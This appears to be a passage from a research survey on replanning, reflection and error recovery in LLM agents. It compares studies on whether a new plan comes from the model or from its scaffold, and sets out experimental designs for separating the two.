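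Among these arrangements, a planning tool that the model calls itself gives the best evidence that the model decided to replan, provided that nothing in the prompt asked it to. The tool's instructions may tell the model to update its list whenever it finishes a step or meets an obstacle. A scaffold can also insert a reminder when the model hasn't updated the list for a while. If a reminder came after every ten calls, replanning would follow a fixed schedule, even though the log would record the model calling the tool. Users may not see these instructions and reminders, so they need the full text the model received to judge what prompted an update.

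A model can also change its plan without updating the tool. It may read an error, switch to another approach and leave its list as it was, so the list describes steps it has abandoned. Counting calls to the tool would miss this recovery.

### One blocked text message, four triggers

Suppose a user asks a phone assistant to text Maya that dinner is at eight. The agent looks up Maya's number and tries to send the message, but gets an error that cellular service is off. The plan that eventually works is to turn the service on and send the message again.

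A planner that runs after every action writes a second plan after the number lookup, before anything has failed. After the error, it writes a third plan, which includes turning on the service, and it writes a fourth once the service is on. The model used the error when it wrote the third plan, but the scaffold would have requested a plan at that point anyway.

Suppose the stall counter is set as in Magentic-One's experiments, and the error leads to the first report of no progress. The Orchestrator then has the agent resend the message, and after that try the number in a different format. Both attempts fail, the counter reaches three, and the scaffold prompts for a reflection and a revised plan. If the Orchestrator had instead responded to the first error by telling the agent to turn on the service, the agent would have recovered and the log would contain no new plan.

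In a system like Shrestha and colleagues', suppose the scaffold has an outdated record that cellular service is on. The error from trying to send a message triggers a rule that deletes this record. A requirement for sending is now unmet, so the search returns a plan to turn on the service and then send the message. (Their rules for phone tasks have the agent check the service before sending, which would normally prevent the error.) A person had written into the scaffold before the run that messages need cellular service. Another of their rules requires the agent to deal with low-battery mode before it turns on the service, so a new plan could change a setting that the user never mentioned, even though no language model proposed the change.

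After reading the error, a model with a plan-updating tool may submit a new list of steps, or it may just turn on the service and resend the message without changing the list.

| Trigger | When a new plan appears | Who or what decided to replan |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | After every action, including the successful lookup | The programmer, in advance |
| Stall counter | After the third report of no progress | The model judged the progress, and the programmer set the limit |
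| Failed call | Immediately after the error | A rule in the scaffold, in response to the phone's error |
| Model's own choice | When the model calls the tool, which may be never | The model, unless an instruction or reminder prompted it |

The error and the plan that followed it are not enough to tell these cases apart. Running the same task with the phone's service already on can identify a scheduled planner, because it will still issue new plans after the lookup and after the message goes through, while a planner triggered by the stall counter or the failed-call rule should issue none.

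## Whether a new plan improves results and gets followed

Each call to a planner makes an agent slower and more expensive, so frequent replanning is worthwhile only if the agent completes more tasks. One of the clearest examples of such an improvement is the web agent of Erdogan and colleagues, whose planner writes a new plan after every action.

### Gains with a trained planner

Erdogan and colleagues tested their agent on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites such as a shop, a map and a discussion forum. The planner and the executor were separate copies of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with three executors: one with no extra training, one trained on 1,113 examples from the benchmark's training data, and one trained on those examples plus 923 synthetic runs.

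| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor | Executor with extra runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85 | 36.36 | 36.97 |
| Untrained, one plan | 14.21 | 17.16 | 23.63 |
| Trained, one plan | 29.63 | 42.42 | 43.63 |
| Trained, new plan after every action | 44.24 | 48.48 | 53.94 |

With the best executor, replanning raised the score by 10.31 percentage points to 53.94%, or 17 more tasks. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the gain of about zero to 21 points. But scores also rose with the other two executors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

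The untrained executor reached 44.24% with replanning, slightly more than the best executor reached with a single plan. Erdogan and colleagues emphasise that this is 34.39 points above the same executor's score without a planner. A trained planner that wrote only one plan accounts for 19.78 of those points, and replanning added the other 14.61.

The researchers also made other changes when they added replanning. They trained the planner on examples of revised plans, which the single-plan version had not seen, and used a training method that needed less compute. The scaffold then called this planner after every action, so a second large model read each new page. The 10.31 points therefore combine the effects of extra training, extra model calls and a different architecture. Testing the retrained planner with only one plan, and an untrained planner that replanned after every action, would have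 helped to separate these effects.

The best executor scored 23.63% with plans from the untrained planner, compared with 36.97% with no planner. Erdogan and colleagues think the planner lacked knowledge of these websites and wrote plans that confused the executor.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from recovering from failure. In the researchers' error analysis, the single-plan agent struggled mostly with tasks that depend on what a page turns out to contain, such as finding the most recent pending order. A new plan can help with such tasks even when nothing has failed, as in the GitHub example.

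### Plans that work better and look less human

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) asked whether revised plans come closer to the plans people write and whether the agent then completes more tasks. The agents worked on 104 tasks on live websites. For each task, a language model drafted a reference plan from steps that human experts had marked as essential, and the researchers corrected the draft by hand.

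The agent wrote its own plan and tried to complete one subgoal at a time. If a judge (another model call) still found a subgoal unmet after several tries, the scaffold requested a new plan, at most once per task. The model was told in the prompt that the previous plan had failed, and it could either start over or continue from the last successful action.

The models wrote their plans in ordinary language or in PDDL, a formal planning notation with steps such as `(filter_by_price "low")`. The table shows, in per cent, how GPT-5 nano's plans compared with the human ones before and after replanning.

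| Measure | Ordinary language | PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps with an exact counterpart | 60.6 → 56.1 | 67.7 → 59.0 |
| Human steps split into several | 29.5 → 33.8 | 22.7 → 19.6 |
| Human steps missing | 4.2 → 4.0 | 2.2 → 14.5 |
| Model's steps with no human counterpart | 29.4 → 35.0 | 15.4 → 15.4 |

Aghzal and colleagues report that GPT-5 nano completed substantially more subgoals and more tasks with the revised plans, although these plans resembled the human ones less.

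Some of the drop in similarity may come from the prompt, which required a model to list only the remaining steps if it chose to continue. Unless the researchers added the finished steps back before the comparison, those steps would count as missing. That might explain the jump from 2.2% to 14.5% in PDDL, but it doesn't explain why plans in ordinary language show no such jump.

A plan that is less like a human's can also suit the agent better, because a weak executor needs more detailed instructions than a person would. GPT-5 nano succeeded on only 36.4% of tasks even with the human reference plans, and 34.2% of its actions changed nothing on the page. When the model split a human step into several, the executor could often achieve a subgoal it had failed before (68% of splits in ordinary language and 73% in PDDL).

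In one log, the agent failed at a step that a new plan could have avoided. The task was to find deals for an amusement park called Great Escape, and the plan was to pick the park from a menu on the operator's website. The agent tried to select it three times and failed each time. The human plan for the same task goes to the park's own page and then to its ticket store, and does not mention the menu.

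As in the early Reflexion results, the agent got a second attempt along with the new plan, so the gain can't be credited to the new plan alone. The study had no condition in which the agent tried again with the old plan, or with a new one written without knowledge of the failure. The rise in completed subgoals is weaker evidence than the rise in completed tasks, because the model writes the subgoals and can choose easier ones. GPT-5 nano judged both, and agreed with the researchers' manual checks in 41 of 50 cases for subgoals and 43 of 50 for whole tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst of the three models at carrying out plans, gained very little from replanning.

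### One plan or a new one at every step

Zambrano and colleagues compared the two on 158 WebArena tasks. They chose these tasks because an agent without a planning module had failed each one in all 25 attempts (five runs with each of five models). Each planning agent attempted every task five times. The table gives percentages for plans written as numbered lists.

| Model | Success rate, one plan | Success rate, new plan each step | Solved at least once, one plan | Solved at least once, new plan each step |
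|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.1 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 9.5 |

The differences in success rate are small enough to be sampling error, since each figure has a standard error of 0.5 to 0.8 points. Changing the format of a single plan made at least as much difference. Gemini's success rate rose from 3.0% to 5.6% when it wrote the plan as a short narrative instead of a list.

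Zambrano and colleagues split the success rate into two factors, the share of tasks solved at least once and the average success rate on those tasks, which they call consistency. With a new plan at every step, Gemini solved 9.5% of tasks at least once with 39% consistency, for a success rate of 3.7%. With a single plan, it solved 5.7% at least once with 53% consistency, for a success rate of 3.0%. They conclude that single plans are more consistent. The data support this for two of the three models, but Qwen's 85% consistency with a single plan is based on only four tasks. The agents also differed in more than how often they planned, since only the single-plan agent had a separate planner.

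Two logs show how the replanning agents got stuck repeating actions. One agent, asked to reduce a product's price by 10%, calculated and entered the correct price. Instead of saving it, the agent took another 10% off and kept cutting the price until it ran out of steps. Another agent, asked to find a walking time on a map website, set the start, destination and mode of travel but never clicked "Go". Its next prompt included a statement that it had just executed step 3 of its plan, reading off the result, and the agent spent the rest of the run waiting for the page to change. The prompt also included an instruction to check whether the plan was still relevant, but this did not help.

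Zambrano and colleagues credit planning with every success on the 158 tasks because the agent without planning had solved none of them. Across all versions, planning agents solved 45 of the tasks at least once, but they had up to 195 attempts per task, compared with 25 for the agent without planning. An agent with a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt would fail all 25 attempts 78% of the time, but would succeed at least once in 195 attempts 86% of the time. Some of the 45 successes could therefore be due to the extra attempts. This fits the researchers' figures, in which the number of tasks that the agent without planning had never solved was still falling, from 188 after one run to 158 after five.

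### One model in three scaffolds

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered predictions, then varied the scaffold while holding the model and the questions fixed. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The study used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each.

The first scaffold was plain ReAct. In the second, a planner wrote one plan and an executor carried it out. In the third, a planner wrote a plan, an actor carried it out, and a rater judged the answer without an answer key. If the rater rejected the answer, the planner revised the plan using the rater's comments. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the harder level, excluding attempts that ended in a particular software error.

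| Model | ReAct | One plan | Plan revised after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 24.5 | 50.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 71.0 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 82.4 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 86.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 82.2 | 77.9 |

Opus 4.7 scored 55.8% with one scaffold and 83.7% with another. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but on these questions Opus's score varied with the scaffold more than any other model's.

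The exact size of that gap is uncertain. The software error affected only Anthropic's models, and only in the two scaffolds with planners. If the affected attempts count as wrong, Opus's gap shrinks to 14 points. Excluding them may overstate the gap, because the error tended to occur when the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from a long record, and long runs probably involve harder questions. ReAct also had a web browser instead of the search tool and no text editor, so part of its deficit may not be due to planning.

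Comparing the last two columns is more useful for assessing replanning, because those scaffolds shared the same tools. Haiku was twice as accurate in the scaffold with revision, Sonnet and Opus scored about the same in both, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini scored 4 and 11 points lower with revision. A rater without an answer key can send back a correct answer, as the models in the self-correction experiments did, which might explain Gemini's lower score. The two scaffolds also have different prompts, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replanning.

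Starace also counted how often an attempt ended in a correct answer after at least one tool call had failed. On the harder level, the average was 38% with ReAct, 57% with the revised plan and 51% with the single plan. These shares partly reflect each scaffold's overall accuracy. But the single-plan scaffold never calls the planner again, so its executor must have recovered from those errors without a new plan from the planner.

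Another registered prediction, that a separate planner would help most on questions that come with a file to read, where the order of operations matters, also failed. Of ten combinations of model and level, one supported it, four contradicted it and five were inconclusive. The one supporting result disappeared once Starace left out the attempts with the software error. Starace acknowledges that the test was weak. Only 16 questions had such files, Haiku answered few of them in any case, and on the harder level Gemini and GPT-5.5 already got every one right with ReAct, so a planner could not improve their scores there.

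The study has other limits. It ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which was not the original intention. The answers to these GAIA questions are also public, so the models may have been trained on some of them.

### Plans that agents do not follow

A higher score with a plan doesn't show that the agent carried out the plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow their plans, using three open models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The model wrote a plan, and the scaffold placed it in the prompt of an ordinary ReAct agent. A program then compared the plan with the agent's recorded actions. It counted the plan's structure as kept only if the agent had carried out every checkable step in the declared order. Other actions could come in between.

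Agents kept the plan's structure in roughly 22–45% of runs on ALFWorld's household tasks, Mind2Web's web tasks and SWE-bench Verified's software repairs, except for Gemma, which kept it in 12.1% of runs on SWE-bench. On WebArena, agents kept it in 42–68% of runs. They were least likely to keep long plans. On ALFWorld, they kept 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

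This is a strict standard, and a low score does not mean that agents ignore their plans. An agent that carries out each step with 80% reliability would complete all of a five-step plan only a third of the time:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Some departures from a plan are also sensible. If the plan is to search the drawers and then the shelves, and the mug turns up in a drawer, a good agent skips the shelves. The measurement is noisy too. On 100 ALFWorld runs, the program's agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators' agreement with each other was similar, at 0.35, so people looking at the same log often disagree about whether the agent followed its plan.

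The success rates support the same conclusion and leave less room for dispute. Adding the plan to the prompt changed the success rate by less than five points in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and lowered it in six.

A new plan in the log may therefore have little effect on what the agent does next. When a revised plan comes between a failure and a success, readers can easily credit the plan for actions it didn't influence. They have to check that the later actions match the new plan and differ from what the agent was already doing.

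Plans do steer some executors. In an experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, better single plans raised the score of the best executor, which they had trained to work from plans, from 23.63% to 43.63%. Even their untrained executor improved from 14.21% to 29.63%.

### Executors that enforce the plan

Oota and colleagues then moved the plan from the prompt into the program. They built four executors, each with its own control loop. One follows a fixed plan step by step. Another revises the remaining steps after each result. A third, the hierarchical executor, splits the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers. The fourth, the search executor, writes about three plans, runs each independently, and has a judge pick the best outcome. The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld tasks solved.

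| Version | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no plan | 44.0 | 53.5 | 11.2 |
| ReAct, plan in the prompt | 48.0 | 54.0 | 15.3 |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 55.6 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| Plan revised after each step | 63.3 | 66.2 | 55.0 |
| Hierarchical | 84.0 | 71.4 | 60.0 |
| Search | 91.8 | 79.6 | 49.5 |
| Model picks one of the four | 72.1 | 66.7 | 56.0 |

The paper's most striking result is DeepSeek's rise from 0.48 with a plan in the prompt to 0.92 with the search executor. The two setups differ in much more than enforcement, since the search executor also gets several attempts. To test whether this explained the gain, Oota and colleagues ran ReAct three times and let the same judge choose. Search still led by 12 to 38 points on ALFWorld, so the extra attempts don't explain all of its advantage.

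Comparing a plan in the prompt with a fixed plan that the scaffold carries out makes the effect of enforcement alone easier to see. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek scored 8 points higher with the enforced plan, Qwen 1 point higher and Gemma 36. On WebArena, DeepSeek scored 10 points lower with it, and the other two hardly changed. Gemma did badly in the plain ReAct loop even without a plan, so its large gain may come from switching to a loop that suits it better.

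When DeepSeek chose among the executors itself, its success rate was 72.1%, well below the rate from using search for every task. Shuffling each model's choices among the tasks gave about the same success rates, so the models showed no reliable ability to match the kind of plan to the task.

The same data allow a fairly direct comparison between keeping a plan and revising it. On ALFWorld, revision raised scores for all three models, by 4 to 11 points. On SWE-bench, it raised DeepSeek's score by 2 points but lowered Qwen's by 6 and Gemma's by 8. Across all four benchmarks, revision did better in seven of 12 comparisons, so a scaffold that revises after every step does not reliably improve results.

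In these executors, the program gives the model the steps in order, so Oota and colleagues treat the order as guaranteed by construction and did not run their checker on these runs. A log from such a system would show the model following its plan closely but, as with the enforced corrections of Li and colleagues, would not show what the model would do if it had a choice.

Completing a plan is also different from completing the task. On ALFWorld, the hierarchical executor solved 60–84% of tasks but finished every part of its plan in only 30–41%. The executor that revised its plan after each step completed all its planned steps in every task but solved only 55–66%. A planner that rewrites the remaining steps after seeing each result can make the plan match the agent's actions, so completing every step of a plan revised this way is not evidence that the original plan guided the agent.

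## Telling the model's contribution from the scaffold's

Researchers have to compare runs to find out what an agent would have done if its scaffold had not prompted it to reflect, critique its work or plan. Four kinds of comparison are practical, and each leaves other explanations open.

| Test | What it can show | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the module but keep the retries | Whether the module adds anything to another attempt | The module uses extra tokens, and its prompt may contain instructions the plain agent never received |
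| Keep the scaffold and change the model | Whether recovery depends on the model | The prompts may suit one model better, or the scaffold may do so much that all models look alike |
| Replace or withhold the module's text | Whether the content of a critique, lesson or plan matters | Nonsense can distract the agent, and the wrong text may still contain useful information |
| Look for revision where no module asks for it | Whether the model revises unprompted | The system prompt may contain a request to revise, or a tool may retry automatically |

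### Separating the verdict from the request

Removing a reflection module can remove both the feedback that an attempt failed and the request to explain why. In VRL-Bench, for example, the memory-free agent received neither. The feedback can help by itself because it can prompt the model to try something different, and on a multiple-choice question it also rules out an option. An experimenter can separate the two effects with a factorial design, which tests the agent with the feedback alone, the request alone, both, and neither.

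Suppose an agent has failed 100 tasks. It gets one more attempt at each and can read the record of the first. The scaffold varies in whether it tells the agent that it failed and whether it asks the agent to review the attempt and write a plan. The table gives invented counts of the tasks solved on the second attempt.

| | No reflection prompt | Reflection prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 20 | 24 |
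| Verdict | 30 | 50 |

The main effect of a factor is the change it produces, averaged over both settings of the other factor:

verdict: [(30 − 20) + (50 − 24)] / 2 = 18

reflection prompt: [(24 − 20) + (50 − 30)] / 2 = 12

The interaction is the difference that the verdict makes to the effect of the prompt:

(50 − 30) − (24 − 20) = 16

The prompt adds 20 successes when the agent receives a verdict that it has failed and only 4 when it doesn't, so the average of 12 describes neither case. Of the 30 extra successes in the full version, the verdict alone would add 10 and the prompt alone 4. The other 16 require both, so there is no correct way to divide them between the two.

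Even an interaction this large could be noise. If each cell came from a separate sample of 100 tasks, the 95% interval would run from about −2 to 34. With 400 tasks per cell, it would run from about 7 to 25.

The example also starts only from failures, so, like Li's study, it can't show how many successes the prompt would spoil. The experimenter should therefore run all four versions on successful first attempts as well.

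### The same scaffold with different models

The choice of scaffold hardly mattered in a comparison by Ríos-García and colleagues, who ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown ions in a solution. They paired three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) with two scaffolds. They also used diagnostic questions to estimate each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain. A statistical model then predicted success from these abilities, the task, the scaffold and the amount of detail in the tool descriptions.

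Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. The paper's abstract attributes the 41.4% to "the base model", which is slightly imprecise because the figure is the share explained by a reasoning score, estimated from 20 to 25 questions per domain.

Neither scaffold had a reflection or planning module, so the 1.5% doesn't estimate what such a module contributes. The first scaffold was ReAct, and the second was structured tool calling, which differed in how the model expressed its actions. A factor's share of the variance also depends on which options the researchers compare. If two scaffolds each handle half the runs and their success rates differ by d percentage points, the choice of scaffold adds d²/4 to the variance. A gap of 4 points adds 4, while a gap of 28 points, about what Starace found for Claude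 Opus 4.7 on GAIA, adds 196.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that scaffold engineering alone can't repair the agents' reasoning. They tested what they regard as an extreme form of scaffolding, starting each new run by replaying steps from an earlier one. In the more procedural domains, such as building a machine-learning pipeline, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate, while steps from failed runs had little effect. In domains that required more open-ended inquiry, only a nearly complete successful run helped.

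This experiment doesn't test reflection either, because the scaffold supplied actions and reasoning but no instruction to diagnose a failure. A success rate that stays level after failed steps could mean that agents recovered from a bad start, or that they learned nothing from it.

A scaffold can also hide large differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines ComtradeBench, where an agent collects trade records from a deliberately unreliable service. In the published version, the scaffold's code, rather than the model, retried failed requests, fetched the remaining pages, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

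Zhang and colleagues ran a factorial experiment with seven models. They varied whether the scaffold or the model made these decisions, and whether the scorer checked the form of the submission or compared its records with the true ones. Under the original scaffold, all seven models submitted identical data and so tied under both scorers. Differences became clear only when the models made the decisions and the scorer checked the records. In that condition, scores for eight models ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B, on a 0-to-1 scale.

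The two models that scored zero may have failed at writing out the whole cleaned set of records, which the task also required, rather than at handling a failed request. To separate the two problems, the researchers tried an intermediate version in which code handled the pages and the model decided only whether to retry or skip after a fault. No model chose to skip in any of 120 runs, so there were no different choices to compare.

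Switching among the four scaffolds supplied with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, changed one model's score by up to 0.267 and changed the ranking of models. How much of a score is due to the scaffold therefore varies greatly with the scaffolds and tasks being compared.

### Lessons replaced with nonsense

If a stored lesson works because of its content, replacing it with nonsense should lower the score. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this substitution in four agent designs that carry experience from one task to another, including ExpeL, which is by a different Zhao and colleagues. The table shows the scores of an ExpeL agent using Qwen3-32B on two sets of 100 questions, each question requiring several facts.

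| Version of the lessons | What the agent saw | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Advice from earlier tasks | 62 | 48 |
| Empty | The heading with nothing under it | 63 | 47 |
| Corrupted | The advice with some words replaced by error tags | 64 | 44 |
| Irrelevant | Remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" | 65 | 45 |
| Filler | Strings of symbols | 64 | 45 |

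Chance could easily produce any of these differences. But the questions are a weak test, because altering the agent's examples of past successes barely changed the scores either. The model may have needed no help. The household and shopping tasks are more informative. Agents did much worse on them when the researchers emptied or replaced the examples, but interfering with the lessons generally had a much smaller effect.

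In ReasoningBank, an agent design that stores only lessons, removing the lessons lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on all four groups of WebArena tasks. But replacing them with corrupted, irrelevant or meaningless text did little harm and sometimes helped slightly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit may come from the mere presence of a block of text. If so, comparing agents with and without a reflection module would overstate the lessons' contribution, and a placebo text would be a better control.

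The result doesn't show whether Reflexion's lessons work, since those concern the same task that the agent is about to repeat. An average can also stay stable while some results improve and others get worse. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which an agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. On the shopping site, 79% of Qwen3-32B's failures of this kind happened because a lesson distracted it from the user's goal, so in those cases it wasn't ignoring the lesson. In VRL-Bench's replay experiment, visible reflections likewise changed the agent's actions far more than its final score.

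Other stored text does matter. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), the scaffold replaces the model's context partway through a task, so the model is trained to keep notes in files. At the first replacement, the researchers split each run into three versions that differed only in the notes, which were left intact, blanked, or swapped for notes from another task in the same environment. Blank notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 points on average, and swapped notes by 11.5.

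The notes had more influence here, probably because they preserved information about the current task that the agent had otherwise lost and because the model had practised using them. Swapped notes did slightly less damage than blank ones, possibly because they contained something useful about the shared environment. If so, they were not a pure placebo.

### Recovery that no module requested

Agents often recover from errors during a run without outside help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop applications. They identified 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 of them, typically within two or three steps. In one record, an agent searching for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the problem at the next step and later reopened the airline's site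 to continue the search.

In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the annotators found no point at which the agent recognised its error. An agent might, for example, switch back and forth between two product pages and then buy the right product without mentioning the loop. Counting written reflections would miss these recoveries, some of which may be luck.

Duan and colleagues define self-recovery to include an agent's built-in retry and reflection mechanisms, and they neither remove these mechanisms nor count their effects separately. The 725 recoveries therefore show what whole agents did without additional help, but they don't establish that the models recovered unprompted. Crediting the models would require inspecting each agent's prompts and control loop.

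On tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, the agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors, compared with 52.7% for Kimi K2.5 and 43.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This suggests that the model matters, but the models made different errors, and some errors are easier to undo than others.

Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from recovering. After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. But an agent that has recovered once has already shown that it can recover from that type of error, so the higher rate could occur without learning. Any learning also hadn't stopped the agent from making the same type of error again.

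Ríos-García and colleagues report less encouraging results for their ReAct agents. In 71% of the records they analysed, the agent never updated a belief, and in 68% it ignored evidence it had gathered. One agent running a molecular simulation mistook a folder for a file and blamed a later problem on the heating rate. It went through three errors without revising any of its six hypotheses.

These figures count steps that the annotator, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could identify in the text. It was also one of the three models in the study, but its annotations agreed closely with people's on a sample of 25 records. Ignored evidence was most common in the procedural domains, where agents were most successful, so it doesn't always lead to failure. The two studies also measure different things. An agent can return to the right input field without writing down a changed belief, and a misplaced word on a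 screen is easier to notice than a false theory about a simulation.

Some scaffolds fall between a plain loop and a reflection module. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), an instruction encourages the coding agent Codex to stop and report when it runs into difficulty. The scaffold then resumes the conversation with a reminder of the goal. This keeps the agent working without asking it for a critique, so a diagnosis that follows comes more from the model than one written in answer to a prompt such as "What went wrong?"

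### When training replaces the prompt

Developers can use reflection to produce a training signal and then train the model to behave the same way without reflection. Removing the reflection module from the finished agent would then not remove the module's effect.

SCoRe (2024), an early method, used reinforcement learning to train a model to give an answer and then correct it in a second turn. The model learned to revise, but the scaffold still had to provide the second turn.

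Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SRPO*, use reflection only during training. The model attempts a task, learns the outcome and writes a short reflection p. It then makes a new attempt without seeing p. For each token aₜ in the new attempt, the training program calculates

rₜ = log π(aₜ | p, x, a₍<t₎) − log π(aₜ | x, a₍<t₎)

where π is the probability the model assigns to the token, x is the task and a₍<t₎ is the text so far. The value is positive if the reflection makes the token more likely. Training strengthens the tokens with above-average values, so the model comes to act more as if it had read the reflection.

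On WebShop, the trained agent succeeded in 64.7% of tasks without writing any reflections at test time. Its success rate was 56.8% when the training feedback consisted only of the outcome, and 54.2% when training used plain retries instead of reflections. The written reflections therefore seem to have helped during training.

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, train an agent to recover from mistakes and unreliable tools. They built 557 practice environments in which tools sometimes return errors, compared successful and failed runs, and had a model turn recurring mistakes into written recovery rules. For one kind of training example, they restored a failed run to the point of its first mistake, added the relevant rule κ to the history h, and had the model continue:

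y ~ π(· | h ⊕ κ)

where ⊕ means adding text to the end. If the continuation y completed the task, they stored the pair (h, y) and left out κ. The model thus learned to produce the recovery from a prompt that no longer contained the rule. Other examples restarted the task from the beginning or included a correction from a simulated user. The user's correction stayed in the prompt, since a real user might send one.

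Qwen3-8B averaged 40.2 across five tool-use benchmarks, 44.7 with Reflexion, and 58.6 after Agent-Reflex training, which includes examples of recovering from mistakes. The gain from training also reflects a great deal of practice with tools. Agent-World, which trains the same model in similar environments without the recovery examples, reached 53.6. On a test with unreliable tools and users, leaving out the Agent-Reflex examples that restart from the first mistake lowered the score from 45.9 to 41.3.

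If an Agent-Reflex model recovers in a plain loop, the recovery should be credited to the model. Calling it spontaneous would be misleading, though, because a scaffold once supplied the rule. The source of the recovery also matters to operators, who can switch off a reflection module by editing a program but would have to retrain or otherwise restrain a model that has learned to recover by itself.

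### Ability elicited or steps supplied

One view is that a reflection prompt merely draws out an ability the model already has. The large effect of the uninformative word "Wait" supports this view. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) argues that self-reflection develops during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Even models that seldom reflect openly have distinctive internal activity in reflective contexts, and altering that activity makes them reflect more or less without further training. The SRPO results also support this view, because training a model on its own reflections worked at least as well as training it on a larger model's reflections.

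The opposing view is that the scaffold supplies steps the model would not take on its own. On ComtradeBench, some models that had tied with the best scored zero once the scaffold stopped making the decisions. The scientific agents rarely revised their beliefs in a plain loop, and the ability to revise only when prompted is no help in a loop that doesn't include such a prompt.

Even asking a model to reflect may produce little real revision. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models had to write new test questions without copying existing ones. Reflection raised their pass rates, but 85.36% of the 567 reflection attempts repeated the original category of failure.

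The two views are compatible, because a model may be able to diagnose a failure but not stop to do so. To find out which applies to a given agent, an experimenter can vary how much the scaffold provides, from a neutral "Continue" to a request for review and then a specific diagnosis. If the agent recovers after "Continue", the model needed no guidance from the scaffold. If it recovers only after the specific diagnosis, the scaffold supplied the diagnosis as well as the pause. The experimenter should keep the number of attempts and tokens the same across conditions, or gains from extra computation may be attributed to a longer prompt.

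### How to judge one revised plan

For a single revised plan in a log, these checks can narrow down where it came from:

1. Read everything the model received before the revision, including system prompts, tool descriptions, stored lessons and automatic reminders. Look for any request to review the work or write a plan.
2. Find the first sign of failure and its source. It may be an error message, a test, a timer, a person or the model's own judgement.
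3. Trace each new idea in the plan to its earliest appearance. An idea that appears in an error message or a stored rule did not originate with the model at that moment.
4. Check whether the assumed cause of the failure has changed, and not just its wording.
5. Check whether the next actions follow the new plan and differ from what the agent was already doing.
6. If possible, return to the point just before the revision and run the agent several times with the request and several times without it, keeping everything else the same.

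Suppose someone reran the second office installation 20 times with the reflection prompt and 20 times without it, and the agent recovered in 14 runs with the prompt and 12 without. The difference would not be good evidence that the prompt helped, and the 12 recoveries would show that the model could often recover without it. If the agent had recovered in only 2 of the runs without the prompt, the prompt would deserve much of the credit for the recovery, though the model would still have come up with the idea of looking for a mirror.
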